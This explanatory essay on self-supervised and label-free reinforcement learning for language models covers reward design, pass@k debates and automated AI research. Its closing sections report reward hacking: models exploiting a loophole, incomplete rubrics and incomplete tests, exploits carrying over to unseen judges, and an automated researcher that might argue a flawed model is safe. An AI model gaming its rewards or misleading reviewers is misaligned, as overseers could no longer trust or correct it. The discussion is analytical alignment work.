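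In supervised learning, a model trains on examples that someone has labelled with the correct output, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and then labels new ones. Unsupervised learning uses no labels and looks for structure in the data, for instance by sorting customers into groups with similar habits. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a score for its actions, but nobody tells it what the best action would have been. Specialists usually count this as a third kind of learning because it neither copies correct examples nor looks for structure in the data.

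Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra describe a fourth kind in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021). A self-supervised model gets its targets from the data itself, usually by predicting a hidden part of an input from the visible part. They prefer this name to "unsupervised", which they call "ill-defined and misleading", because such training gives a model far more feedback than supervised or reinforcement learning does. A text of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 targets in pretraining, while an attempt of the same length in RLVR usually receives one number as its reward.

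*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim et al., 2023) lists many ways to obtain targets from images and video. Researchers have trained networks to restore the colours of photographs turned grey, to work out how far a photograph has been rotated, and to predict the sound removed from a video. They call these exercises pretext tasks because they mainly want the general knowledge that the networks gain from them.

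Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in the form of the feedback, which is a score instead of a correct output. Self-supervised learning still uses correct outputs, but takes them from the data instead of someone's labels. A score can also be based on the data, so "self-supervised reinforcement learning" is not a contradiction.

### How researchers use the words

Guo and colleagues attribute R1-Zero's abilities to "pure reinforcement learning" and "self-evolution". They use "pure" to mean that the model needed no human-written reasoning. They state that its reward compares final answers with ground truth.

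Other researchers use stronger terms. Shafayat and colleagues call their voting method "self-supervision via majority voting". Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put "self-supervised RL" in the subtitle of *Co-rewarding* and also call such methods "label-free". Chen and colleagues describe their system as "fully self-supervised" because the model also writes the questions. *RESTRAIN* (2025), which also trains without reference answers, uses the term "self-driven RL". He and colleagues group most of these methods under "unsupervised RLVR", although LeCun and Misra wanted to retire the word "unsupervised".

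### Does a human-designed reward rule the label out?

One objection applies to all these methods. People chose the reward, so the model is not supervising itself and the term must be wrong.

But people also chose the objective in next-token prediction, the standard example of self-supervised learning. They split the text into tokens and wrote the formula that penalises bad predictions. Researchers also decided that a network could learn something useful by predicting how far a photograph had been rotated. Balestriero and colleagues describe a "dizzying set of choices" in self-supervised training. If a method couldn't be called self-supervised because people chose its objective, no method would qualify.

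Some of these choices depend on judgements about what matters. SimCLR, a method for images, makes two versions of a photograph by cropping it, blurring it or changing its colours, and trains a network to represent both versions similarly. Whoever chose those changes decided that colour should matter little. This may be a poor choice for a network that has to tell ripe fruit from unripe fruit, but the training is still self-supervised because nobody labelled the photographs.

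The useful test of whether training is self-supervised is where its targets come from. In self-supervised learning, they come from the data, not from labels someone made for the task.

### Reference answers, votes and executors

R1-Zero fails this test on most of its problems because its mathematics reward depends on reference answers. Examiners wrote these as the correct answers to particular questions, so they are labels, even if DeepSeek found most of them ready-made, much as pretraining uses existing text. The puzzles that a program generated and checked are an exception, since they needed no answer from a person, but their score comes from the rules of the game rather than from a hidden part of the data.

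He and colleagues classify a similar case, Nemotron-CrossThink, differently. It collects questions and answers from the web and turns them into multiple-choice problems that a program can mark. He and colleagues include it among the methods that use unlabelled data because it needs no new annotation, but the answers it collects are labels too.

Majority voting passes the test in a broad sense, because the target is the model's own most common answer. Researchers call such a target a pseudo-label, and Balestriero and colleagues include pseudo-labels among the origins of self-supervised learning. However, *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) calls the same basic idea self-training, cites work on it from 1965 and classes it as semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data. "Self-training" is the more informative name for voting, because it shows that the model learns from its own predictions.

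Voting does not fit LeCun and Misra's usual description so well, because the answer to a problem isn't a hidden part of the problem. This affects how far a developer can trust the target. If a web page states that 7 × 8 is 54, 54 is a false answer but still the right target for predicting that page. The page also stays the same during training, whereas a vote records only what the model currently tends to answer, so its errors can grow along with the model's own. *RESTRAIN* tries to limit this by penalising overconfident attempts and problems on which the answers agree too little.

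*Co-rewarding* borrows a technique from self-supervised learning as well as the name. One version pairs each problem with a rephrased copy, much as SimCLR pairs two versions of a photograph. The most common answer to the original becomes the target for the copy, and vice versa. If the most common answer is 12 for the original and 9 for the copy, attempts at the original that end in 12 get no reward, even though they agree with one another. In a second version, the target is the most common answer from a separate teacher, which is a slowly updated average of the model in training.

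Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the MATH problems with several rewards:

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Reference answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Vote on the rephrased problem | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Vote by the teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |

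Both versions beat reference answers on GSM8K but not on the other three tests. Before training, the model scored 27.8% on GSM8K, which is strangely low given its 72.4% on the harder MATH-500, so part of the GSM8K gain may come from learning how to present an answer.

Zhang and colleagues report stable training, and their design makes it harder, though not impossible, for the model to earn rewards by agreeing with itself. A model that answered every question with the same number would also give that number for the rephrased copy, and a teacher that follows the model would eventually do the same.

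*Absolute Zero* is a borderline case. Its solver supplies a missing program, input or output, which looks very much like a pretext task. The target comes from running a program, as it does when a model predicts the rotation of a photograph and a program has turned the image and recorded the angle. But the photographs exist before training starts, whereas the model in *Absolute Zero* writes its own data. The reward also accepts any input that produces the right output, so it sometimes applies a rule rather than comparing the answer with a hidden original.

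Chen and colleagues' use of "fully" is doubtful for the same reason. Self-supervised learning has never required the model to write its own data, and people wrote nearly all the text used in pretraining. A system that starts without data has no hidden part of an example to predict, so it must get its targets from votes, an executor or tests that the model writes.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training

The best fit for the term is a reward taken from ordinary text. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, turn next-token prediction into a reasoning problem. The model reads the beginning of a text, reasons about how it might continue and then commits to a prediction. The reward is

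$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \bar{y} = \bar{x}_{\geq t}[1:l] \text{ and } l \in \mathcal{L} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the prediction as a string of bytes, and $l$ is its length. The first $l$ bytes of the actual continuation are $\bar{x}_{\geq t}[1:l]$, and $\mathcal{L}$ contains the lengths at which a token of that continuation ends. The prediction must therefore match the text exactly and stop at the end of a token, but it may cover more than one token.

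In one of the paper's examples, the text "Electric force grows with charge" continues with "size". Predicting "size" earns 1. Predicting "siz" earns 0 if "size" is a single token, because it stops partway through. "Magnitude" also earns 0, although it would be equally good physics. The reward measures agreement with what the writer wrote, which persuasive reasoning cannot change.

Dong and colleagues call this reward "intrinsic", meaning that it comes from within the text, while He and colleagues classify it as external, meaning that it comes from outside the model. They disagree only about words. Under the definition used here, the reward is external.

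The researchers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that had learned from R1's solutions. They used a smaller model to find and discard positions where the next token was easy to guess, then trained with GRPO on eight attempts per position. On the easiest of three groups of held-out positions, the original model predicted 41.6% of tokens correctly without reasoning, but only 3.3% when it had to reason first, presumably because it had learned to solve problems and not to continue texts. After training, it predicted 45.1% correctly with reasoning. On the hardest group, the original model predicted 20.4% correctly without reasoning, and the trained model predicted 23.8% correctly with it.

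The training also helped with ordinary problems. On 200 questions with checkable answers, the original model scored 51.2% before a round of RLVR and 52.7% after it. The model trained on next-token reasoning scored 56.3% before the same round and 58.3% after it. With so few questions, a gap of about five points is encouraging but not conclusive. Ordinary next-token training on the same text cut the original model's score to 10.7%, so the benefit did not come simply from training on more mathematics.

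Dong and colleagues present the method as a way to train on general web text, but they tested it on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. If a solution ends with "so the answer is 42" and the training hides the 42, the hidden token is the reference answer. The reward then checks the same thing as R1-Zero's accuracy reward, though the model can see the worked solution. The method differs in that it can score any position in any text, without anyone having identified a question and its answer.

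The training also uses a lot of computation for each target. In 1,000 steps of 256 positions each, the model made about two million attempts at about 256,000 positions, roughly the length of two novels.

### RLP

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, criticise these experiments because they started from a model that could already reason, which makes it unclear whether the method would help a base model. They also object to the all-or-nothing reward and the need for a second model to select positions. Their own method asks how much a piece of reasoning raises the probability of the token that actually comes next:

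$$r(c) = \ln \frac{p(x \mid h, c)}{\bar{p}(x \mid h)}$$

Here $x$ is the next token in the text, $h$ is everything before it and $c$ is the reasoning, which the paper calls a thought. The model in training is $p$, and the baseline $\bar{p}$ is a slowly updated average of that model that predicts the token without a thought. If the baseline gives the actual token a probability of 0.2 and a thought raises this to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.92. A thought that lowers it to 0.1 gives a reward of −0.69. Averaged over possible next tokens, the reward equals the reduction in the standard next-token loss, so the method applies the goal of pretraining to the reasoning.

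Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the baseline as a safeguard against reward hacking, but in the algorithm as they write it, the baseline has no effect on the update. The model produces several thoughts for each position, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each thought's reward. Every thought in the group has the same baseline, so the subtraction cancels it. If the actual token has a probability of 0.5 after one thought and 0.1 after another, the advantages are +1.61 and −1.61 whether the baseline is 0.2 or 0.8. Training therefore reinforces the better thought even when, as with a baseline of 0.8, both make the prediction worse than no thought at all.

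The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a billion tokens of general text, including academic papers, textbooks and web pages. To save computation, the researchers rewarded predictions at only one random position in each document. They then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. The scores are averages over tests of mathematics and science.

| Pretraining added to Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Average score | After the same later training |
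|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary next-token prediction on the same text | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

RLP needs far more computation per token than ordinary pretraining, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that it still did better when ordinary pretraining used 35 times as much data, which made the computation about equal. In their figures, RLP's lead halves with later training, from 5.2 points to 2.6, which contradicts their claim that the gains "compound".

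RLP raised the average of a larger model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, from 42.8 to 61.3. Much of this gain probably reflects ability the model already had but did not show. Before RLP, it scored 25% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. Later training without RLP raised that score to 41%. After both versions had gone through the later training, the RLP version led by about five points in mathematics and six in science.

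RLP is better evidence for self-supervised reasoning than *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, because it improved a base model using mostly general text. Related methods change what the model predicts. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has a model reason about the next segment of a text, and calls this objective self-supervised. A good prediction of a whole sentence will rarely match the original word for word, so the comparison has to be looser, and someone has to decide what counts as close enough.

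He and colleagues also describe DuPO, in which a model has to recover its original input from its output. A translation model, for example, could turn its French translation back into English, with the original English as the target. This passes the test, but the reward needs careful design, because a model rewarded only for reconstruction could score perfectly by leaving the text in English.

### The methods by source

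| Method | Tasks | Answers | Checker | Criterion set by people | Self-supervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Mostly exams and contests | Mostly reference answers and software tests | Answer matcher or code executor | Correct final answer in the right format | No |
| Majority voting (Shafayat and colleagues) | Competition problems | The model's most common answer | Answer matcher | Agreement among attempts | Broadly, but the targets may be wrong |
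| *Co-rewarding* (Zhang and colleagues) | Collected problems, some rephrased | A vote on the other version, or by a teacher | Answer matcher | Agreement across versions or with the teacher | Broadly, but the targets may be wrong |
| *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen and colleagues) | The model, on a topic that people set | A vote, or tests that the model writes | Answer matcher or code executor | Agreement, or passing the tests | Broadly, but the targets may be wrong |
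| *Absolute Zero* | The model | Python | Code executor | Correct reasoning about programs | Borderline |
| *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong and colleagues) | Existing text | The next tokens in the text | Exact comparison | Predicting what the writer wrote | Yes |
| RLP (Hatamizadeh and colleagues) | Existing text | The next token in the text | The model's probability for that token | Reasoning that makes the text easier to predict | Yes |

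### Self-supervised, label-free and autonomous

Papers often use "self-supervised", "label-free" and "autonomous" interchangeably, but a method can be one of these without being the others.

A self-supervised method takes its training targets from the data, so developers could train on much more data without paying people to label it. But the targets may still be false, and the reward may not measure anything useful.

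Calling training "label-free" is a weaker claim than calling it "self-supervised", because it means only that nobody supplied answers for the training problems. Some rewards are label-free but not self-supervised in the usual sense. A reward for confidence has no target, since it favours whatever the model is already sure of. A Countdown checker needs no labels because the rules of the game determine the score.

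A label-free stage can also depend on labels used elsewhere, so readers should check where the problems and the starting model came from. Dong and colleagues' starting model had learned from R1, which had trained on reference answers. Zhang and colleagues withheld the answers to the MATH problems, but the collection's compilers had chosen problems with definite answers. In a raw collection, some questions would be ambiguous or impossible, and a vote would still reward the model for agreeing on answers to them.

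A system is autonomous to the extent that it makes decisions people would otherwise make, including which tasks to attempt and what counts as success. A system can fit either of the other descriptions without being autonomous. Ordinary pretraining is self-supervised, yet people decide everything about it except the values of the parameters. Conversely, a system that chose its own goals and then paid experts to label examples would be highly autonomous, although its learning would be supervised.

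Phrases such as "self-evolution" and "self-driven" need the most care because they suggest autonomy. Guo and colleagues write that they "simply provide" the model "with the right incentives" and that it then develops its strategies autonomously. That is a fair description of R1-Zero because it attributes only the strategies to the model and the incentives to DeepSeek.

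## Does human design of the reward cap what a model can learn?

DeepSeek chose R1-Zero's incentives, and the model developed its own strategies. People who say that such an arrangement limits self-improvement may mean any of three things:

- A limit on level: a model cannot become better at a task than the people who designed its reward.
- A limit on direction: a model improves mainly at what its reward measures.
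- A limit on pace: models improve only as fast as people can build tasks and checkers.

Any of these could hold without the others, and each needs different evidence.

### Can a model surpass the people who designed its reward?

Copying can limit how good a model becomes, because a student who only copies a teacher's solutions will rarely outgrow the teacher. Guo and colleagues accept this, which is why they gave R1-Zero no examples to imitate. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can use any method to reach it, and they predict that models trained this way will surpass people in fields where a verifier can evaluate the work.

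Board games support the view that a human-defined reward need not cap what a model can learn. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. Its reward depended only on who won, so its designers had to know the rules of Go but didn't have to play it well. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such programs can keep improving without an explicit upper bound.

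Scoring programs in a contest also doesn't require the skill to write them. R1's Codeforces rating of 2,029 put it at the 96th percentile, and DeepSeek's engineers only had to run its programs against tests to score them. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad using rewards from a checker that applies only the rules of logic.

In general, human design of the reward doesn't cap the level of skill a model can reach. It can still limit learning to some extent where a person or a model has to judge quality. Judging is usually easier than doing, so readers could reward a novel better than any they could write, but they can't reliably reward an improvement they don't notice.

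Unlike most tasks, Go also has the advantage that even random play produces rewards, because one of the two players wins. Random text almost never earns a reward, partly because, as Yue and colleagues note, language has far more possible outputs than a game does. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from on each move, while a language model typically chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000.

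Developers start from a pretrained model because it already produces correct answers often enough to earn rewards. Yue and colleagues call this a double-edged sword, because attempts that differ from the model's typical outputs are usually nonsense and earn no reward. If they are right, the pretrained model could limit what training achieves even when the reward doesn't.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

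Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR gives a model abilities that its base model lacks. Their paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS and is still disputed.

They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

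In practice, researchers don't know $p$. They sample $n$ attempts, count the number $c$ that are correct, and calculate the chance that $k$ of those attempts, picked at random, would include a correct one:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With one correct attempt out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Ordinary accuracy (pass@1) can rise while pass@k falls for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@64 is 99.9%. After training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@64 falls to 50%.

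Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on 821 competition problems that it did not train on.

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as accurate on a single attempt, but it solved about 43 fewer when given 256 attempts at each problem.

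The researchers also listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

A base model could in theory get its extra successes by guessing, since AIME answers are whole numbers. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model solved. Of the six problems they could judge for the base model, five had at least one solution with sound reasoning, compared with four of six for the trained model. A program that passes a full set of tests is even harder to guess than an AIME answer.

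They concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable without giving it new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat the base model at every $k$. This method, called distillation, can pass on new abilities but requires a stronger teacher model.

The paper's results only partly support this conclusion. After 150 steps, the GRPO model solved 97.2% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), one point more than the base model. Of the six training algorithms compared, one (Reinforce++) slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets. Where the GRPO model fell below the base model, the gap grew as training went on.

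### Gains that the average hides

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation. A small increase in $p$ raises a problem's pass@k by this amount per unit of $p$:

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 is already almost 1, so further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise it. Ordinary training includes such problems anyway. Each round makes the model's most common solutions more likely and its rarer ones less likely, and some hard problems can be solved only by the rare ones.

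The argument depends on treating one success in eight attempts as proof that a problem has nothing left to gain, which is slightly too strong. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight attempts, yet its pass@256 is only 92%. The researchers' more careful calculation allows for this uncertainty and still assigns 97% of the potential benefit to problems with no success in eight attempts.

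Their training runs fit the explanation. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, because it is a net figure. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some of them but stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem one time in a thousand will fail 256 attempts in a row 77% of the time.

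The researchers then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so a group of all-wrong attempts contributes nothing to training. The researchers instead gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1 without subtracting the average. This made the sampled mistakes less likely and left more probability for other answers, including correct ones the model hadn't yet tried. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

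A method that concentrates training on the least-solved problems raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, whereas GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The gain amounts to three of the test's 30 problems. On three larger tests, the method stayed within half a point of the base model. The method prevented the losses, but these results are weak evidence that it taught the model many new abilities. The experiments used only one training set and models with about seven billion parameters.

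When Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every test. They interpret part of the early pass@1 gain from RLVR as the model learning to present answers in the expected form rather than to reason better.

### Where a new solution could come from

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controls what a small model knows before reinforcement learning. Its problems use arithmetic in which numbers start again from 0 after 10. For example, starting with 7, adding 3 and multiplying by 5 gives 50, which becomes 6 after subtracting four elevens. The model computes the result in an evaluation problem, and works back from the result to the starting number in an inversion problem. The numbers also have random new names, so the model can't rely on familiar arithmetic.

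Researchers taught one copy of a model to reason forwards from the start, another to reason backwards from the end, and a third to do both. All three solved about 80% of short problems. The researchers then trained each copy with GRPO on longer ones. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%. The copy that knew both strategies reached at least 95%, because it learned to reason forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems.

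Reinforcement learning produced no new strategy in any run. It improved the execution of a known strategy, but only when the problems were harder than those in the earlier fine-tuning. The experiment shows how a model can improve greatly by choosing well among methods it already has. However, it used a model with 1.5 billion parameters on an artificial task, so it doesn't establish that larger models never invent strategies.

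A model can become able to solve new problems without learning any new kind of step, by executing the steps it already knows more reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the solution about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will complete the solution in about 12% of attempts.

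*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) provides a possible example, in which a model that reads images was trained to solve mazes. The base model solved none of the mazes that required at least five steps or two turns, even with 512 attempts. After RLVR, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes and some that were longer than any in its training. The paper concludes that the base model could not have solved these mazes with any number of attempts. 512 failures can't prove that, but the model clearly improved in practice.

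Evidence on combining skills is mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills they had trained on, but almost always failed on problems that required two at once. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by combining other problems, which raised pass@k at every model size tested. These results suggest that models learn to combine skills more readily when the reward covers the combinations, although the two papers used different tests.

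Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found more transfer in Countdown, where their models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and used arrangements of operations they had not practised. The models mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and continued to struggle with expressions such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), where the nested operations are on the right.

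The form of the reward also matters, and more human design can extend what a model learns. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) replaced a right-or-wrong reward with one based on how many single-character edits separate the model's output from a target text. If the target is "kitten", "mitten" is one edit away and earns more than an unrelated word, whereas a right-or-wrong reward gives both 0. With this partial credit, the models learned behaviour that they did not learn from the right-or-wrong reward. This score requires the designer to supply a target text rather than only a final answer.

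### What counts as a new ability

Much of the disagreement depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A language model gives every text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem. By that standard, training could never add an ability, even to an untrained Go network, since it could already play a perfect game by chance.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. They defend their comparison by pointing out that the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical to run. This standard is reasonable, but it means that whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts are allowed. A model that goes from solving a problem once in 27,000 attempts to once in eight would count as having gained a new ability, even if it could already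 produce every step of the solution.

The evidence that ordinary RLVR makes models more reliable is much stronger than the evidence for new abilities of this kind. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training in stages of increasing difficulty can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes which outputs a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

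These findings suggest that what a model can learn depends on the starting model, the difficulty of the problems and whether the reward gives credit for partial progress. None of them shows that the designers' own ability sets the limit. People choose all three factors, but they can choose them well without being able to solve the problems themselves.

### Does a model improve mainly at what its reward measures?

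DeepSeek published scores for R1-Zero and for each stage of R1, which make the limit on direction easy to see. R1-Zero received rewards only for correct answers and format. R1 went through four stages:

1. Dev1 learned from several thousand examples of conversational reasoning.
2. Dev2 added reinforcement learning focused on reasoning, with the language-consistency reward.
3. Dev3 added supervised fine-tuning on reasoning and general material.
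4. The final R1 added reinforcement learning with both rule-based and learned rewards.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics Olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
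| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred responses) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

R1-Zero was excellent at competition mathematics, scoring within two points of R1 on AIME, but poor at producing responses that a judge preferred, scoring 63 points below R1 on AlpacaEval. When DeepSeek began rewarding preferred responses, the AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points and the AIME score by only 1.7. These results are consistent with the reward limiting which skills a model improves.

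The table is still not a controlled comparison. An equally large part of the AlpacaEval difference, 25.4 points, is between R1-Zero and Dev1, which had not yet received any reinforcement learning. Training on examples can change how a model writes, even without a reward. R1-Zero also mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to follow, so its low score may partly reflect poor presentation rather than a lack of knowledge or skill.

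In the final stage, DeepSeek added general prompts and learned rewards at the same time, and it continued to reward correct reasoning. A reward for helpfulness probably did not cause the 283-point rise in the Codeforces rating during that stage. The preference scores may also have been inflated because the judge was similar to the one used to produce R1's reward data.

R1 scored almost the same as R1-Zero on SimpleQA, which makes sense because practice at reasoning doesn't teach a model new facts. On the Chinese Olympiad, R1 scored more than nine points below R1-Zero, a drop that its slightly higher AIME score doesn't reveal.

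Ahmadi and colleagues' experiment is a better test of what the reward contributes, because they changed only the added reward, keeping the starting model and problems the same. Accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 3.0% to 64.9% depending on the reward. A reward meant to help can therefore train a model to do something other than what its designer intended.

Training a model on one task can also improve its performance on others. After *Absolute Zero* trained a coding model entirely on programs, the model's average mathematics score rose by 15 points. Careful, step-by-step work helps in both subjects, so a reward for one can improve the other. A reward still tends to limit which skills improve. How far the improvement extends depends on how much the rewarded task has in common with other tasks, and developers usually have to test this because they can't determine it from the reward alone.

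### Does progress wait for people to build tasks and checkers?

He and colleagues describe human supervision as a bottleneck. Progress would slow to the speed of the experts if every new task and checker required an expert's time, but some never did. A few lines of code can generate unlimited Countdown puzzles, and DeepSeek's agents now build and inspect programming tasks in large numbers.

The wider automation of AI research further weakens the limit on pace. According to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Claude's developer, Anthropic, counts Claude as leading 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise it.

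This figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time, Claude's part took no time, and people did the other 74% at their usual speed, the research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, automating 90% would make it ten times as fast. As automation grows, the remaining human work increasingly limits the speed. The real effect could be larger, because the calculation leaves out experiments that a company would never have run without Claude, or smaller, if people spend much time checking the results.

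OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had developed an automated "research intern". Under human direction, it can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine what is publicly known about AI's role in AI research. Several leading developers report that AI writes most of their new code. But no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, though companies may have undisclosed systems that do. Developers also don't report systematically how much of their work AI does, how much computing power its experiments use or how many improvements come from its ideas, so it is unclear how much AI is speeding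 up the research.

In each case, people still appear to set the measure of success. Under Anthropic's definition, the task is given and people remain in charge of supervision. OpenAI's intern needs a task that is already well defined, and defining a research task well includes deciding what counts as completing it.

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) describes a smaller case, A-Evolve-Training, a system tasked with improving a 30-billion-parameter language model. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques and used the results to plan the next experiments. The model's benchmark scores improved modestly. The system made many decisions that a researcher would otherwise have made, but its target was still a benchmark score.

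The regress argument does not imply that people must be involved often. Setting a measure takes much less work than marking every answer, so depending on people to set it need not slow progress much. A company could spend a week choosing a benchmark and then let agents work towards it for months.

The measure can still slow progress when it no longer separates good models from better ones, because researchers then need new tests. They also need to distinguish a better model from one that has learned to exploit its tests, as Live Science notes. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, raised a broader objection, telling Live Science that a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. Real experiments may take months, even if a model can propose them quickly.

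The evidence therefore suggests that human reward design limits how fast models improve, and that people can gradually relax this limit. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, expects people to hand over responsibility gradually and doubts that there will be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

### What the dependence means for alignment

Dependence on human-designed rewards is an advantage for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because people can change the reward when a model learns the wrong thing. DeepSeek did this when R1-Zero mixed languages, and Helff and colleagues did it when a model listed labels instead of finding a rule. If a system chose its own final measure of success, people would have no equally direct way to correct its goal.

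According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI believes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors, should go ahead only if people stay in control, and that an informed public should have a democratic say. OpenAI also admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach fully automated self-improvement safely.

The opposing view is that people who control the reward also pass their mistakes on to the model, because training optimizes a faulty reward as readily as a good one. A model trained with Egashira and colleagues' "python" loophole ended up giving almost no correct answers, and one trained on Mahmoud and colleagues' incomplete rubrics learned to make more false claims. People can correct such errors only after they notice them, and in both cases they could not have detected the problem from the reward the model was earning.

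Automation could make these errors harder to notice, because people see a smaller share of what a model learns from when agents write the tasks, build the checkers and inspect the results. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents already have access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence future systems, for instance by weakening a checker used to train later models.

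The damage also depends on whether reward hacking spreads beyond the task where a model learned it. Zhang's model received undeserved rewards by passing incomplete software tests, but its accuracy on other problems barely changed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the exploit did spread, since the invented policies also received favorable ratings from a judge not used in training.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' small model suggests one reason for the difference. Even when 90% of the problems favoured forward reasoning, the model used backward reasoning on most of the rest, because training rewarded that too. A hack may likewise stay confined to one kind of task if the model also trains on tasks where the hack fails, but no reward corrects its use on tasks outside the training.

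Neither Zhang nor Liu and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to cheat on tasks also becomes deceptive in unrelated situations, which would be more serious. Their results support testing for this separately, because a model can exploit a reward without getting worse at other problems, and can also use an exploit on a judge it has not encountered in training.

OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety and alignment. That would help people find mistakes they had overlooked in rewards. But the automated researcher would also need a measure of success. If that measure rewarded arguments merely for persuading a reviewer, the researcher could produce convincing evidence that a flawed model was safe.
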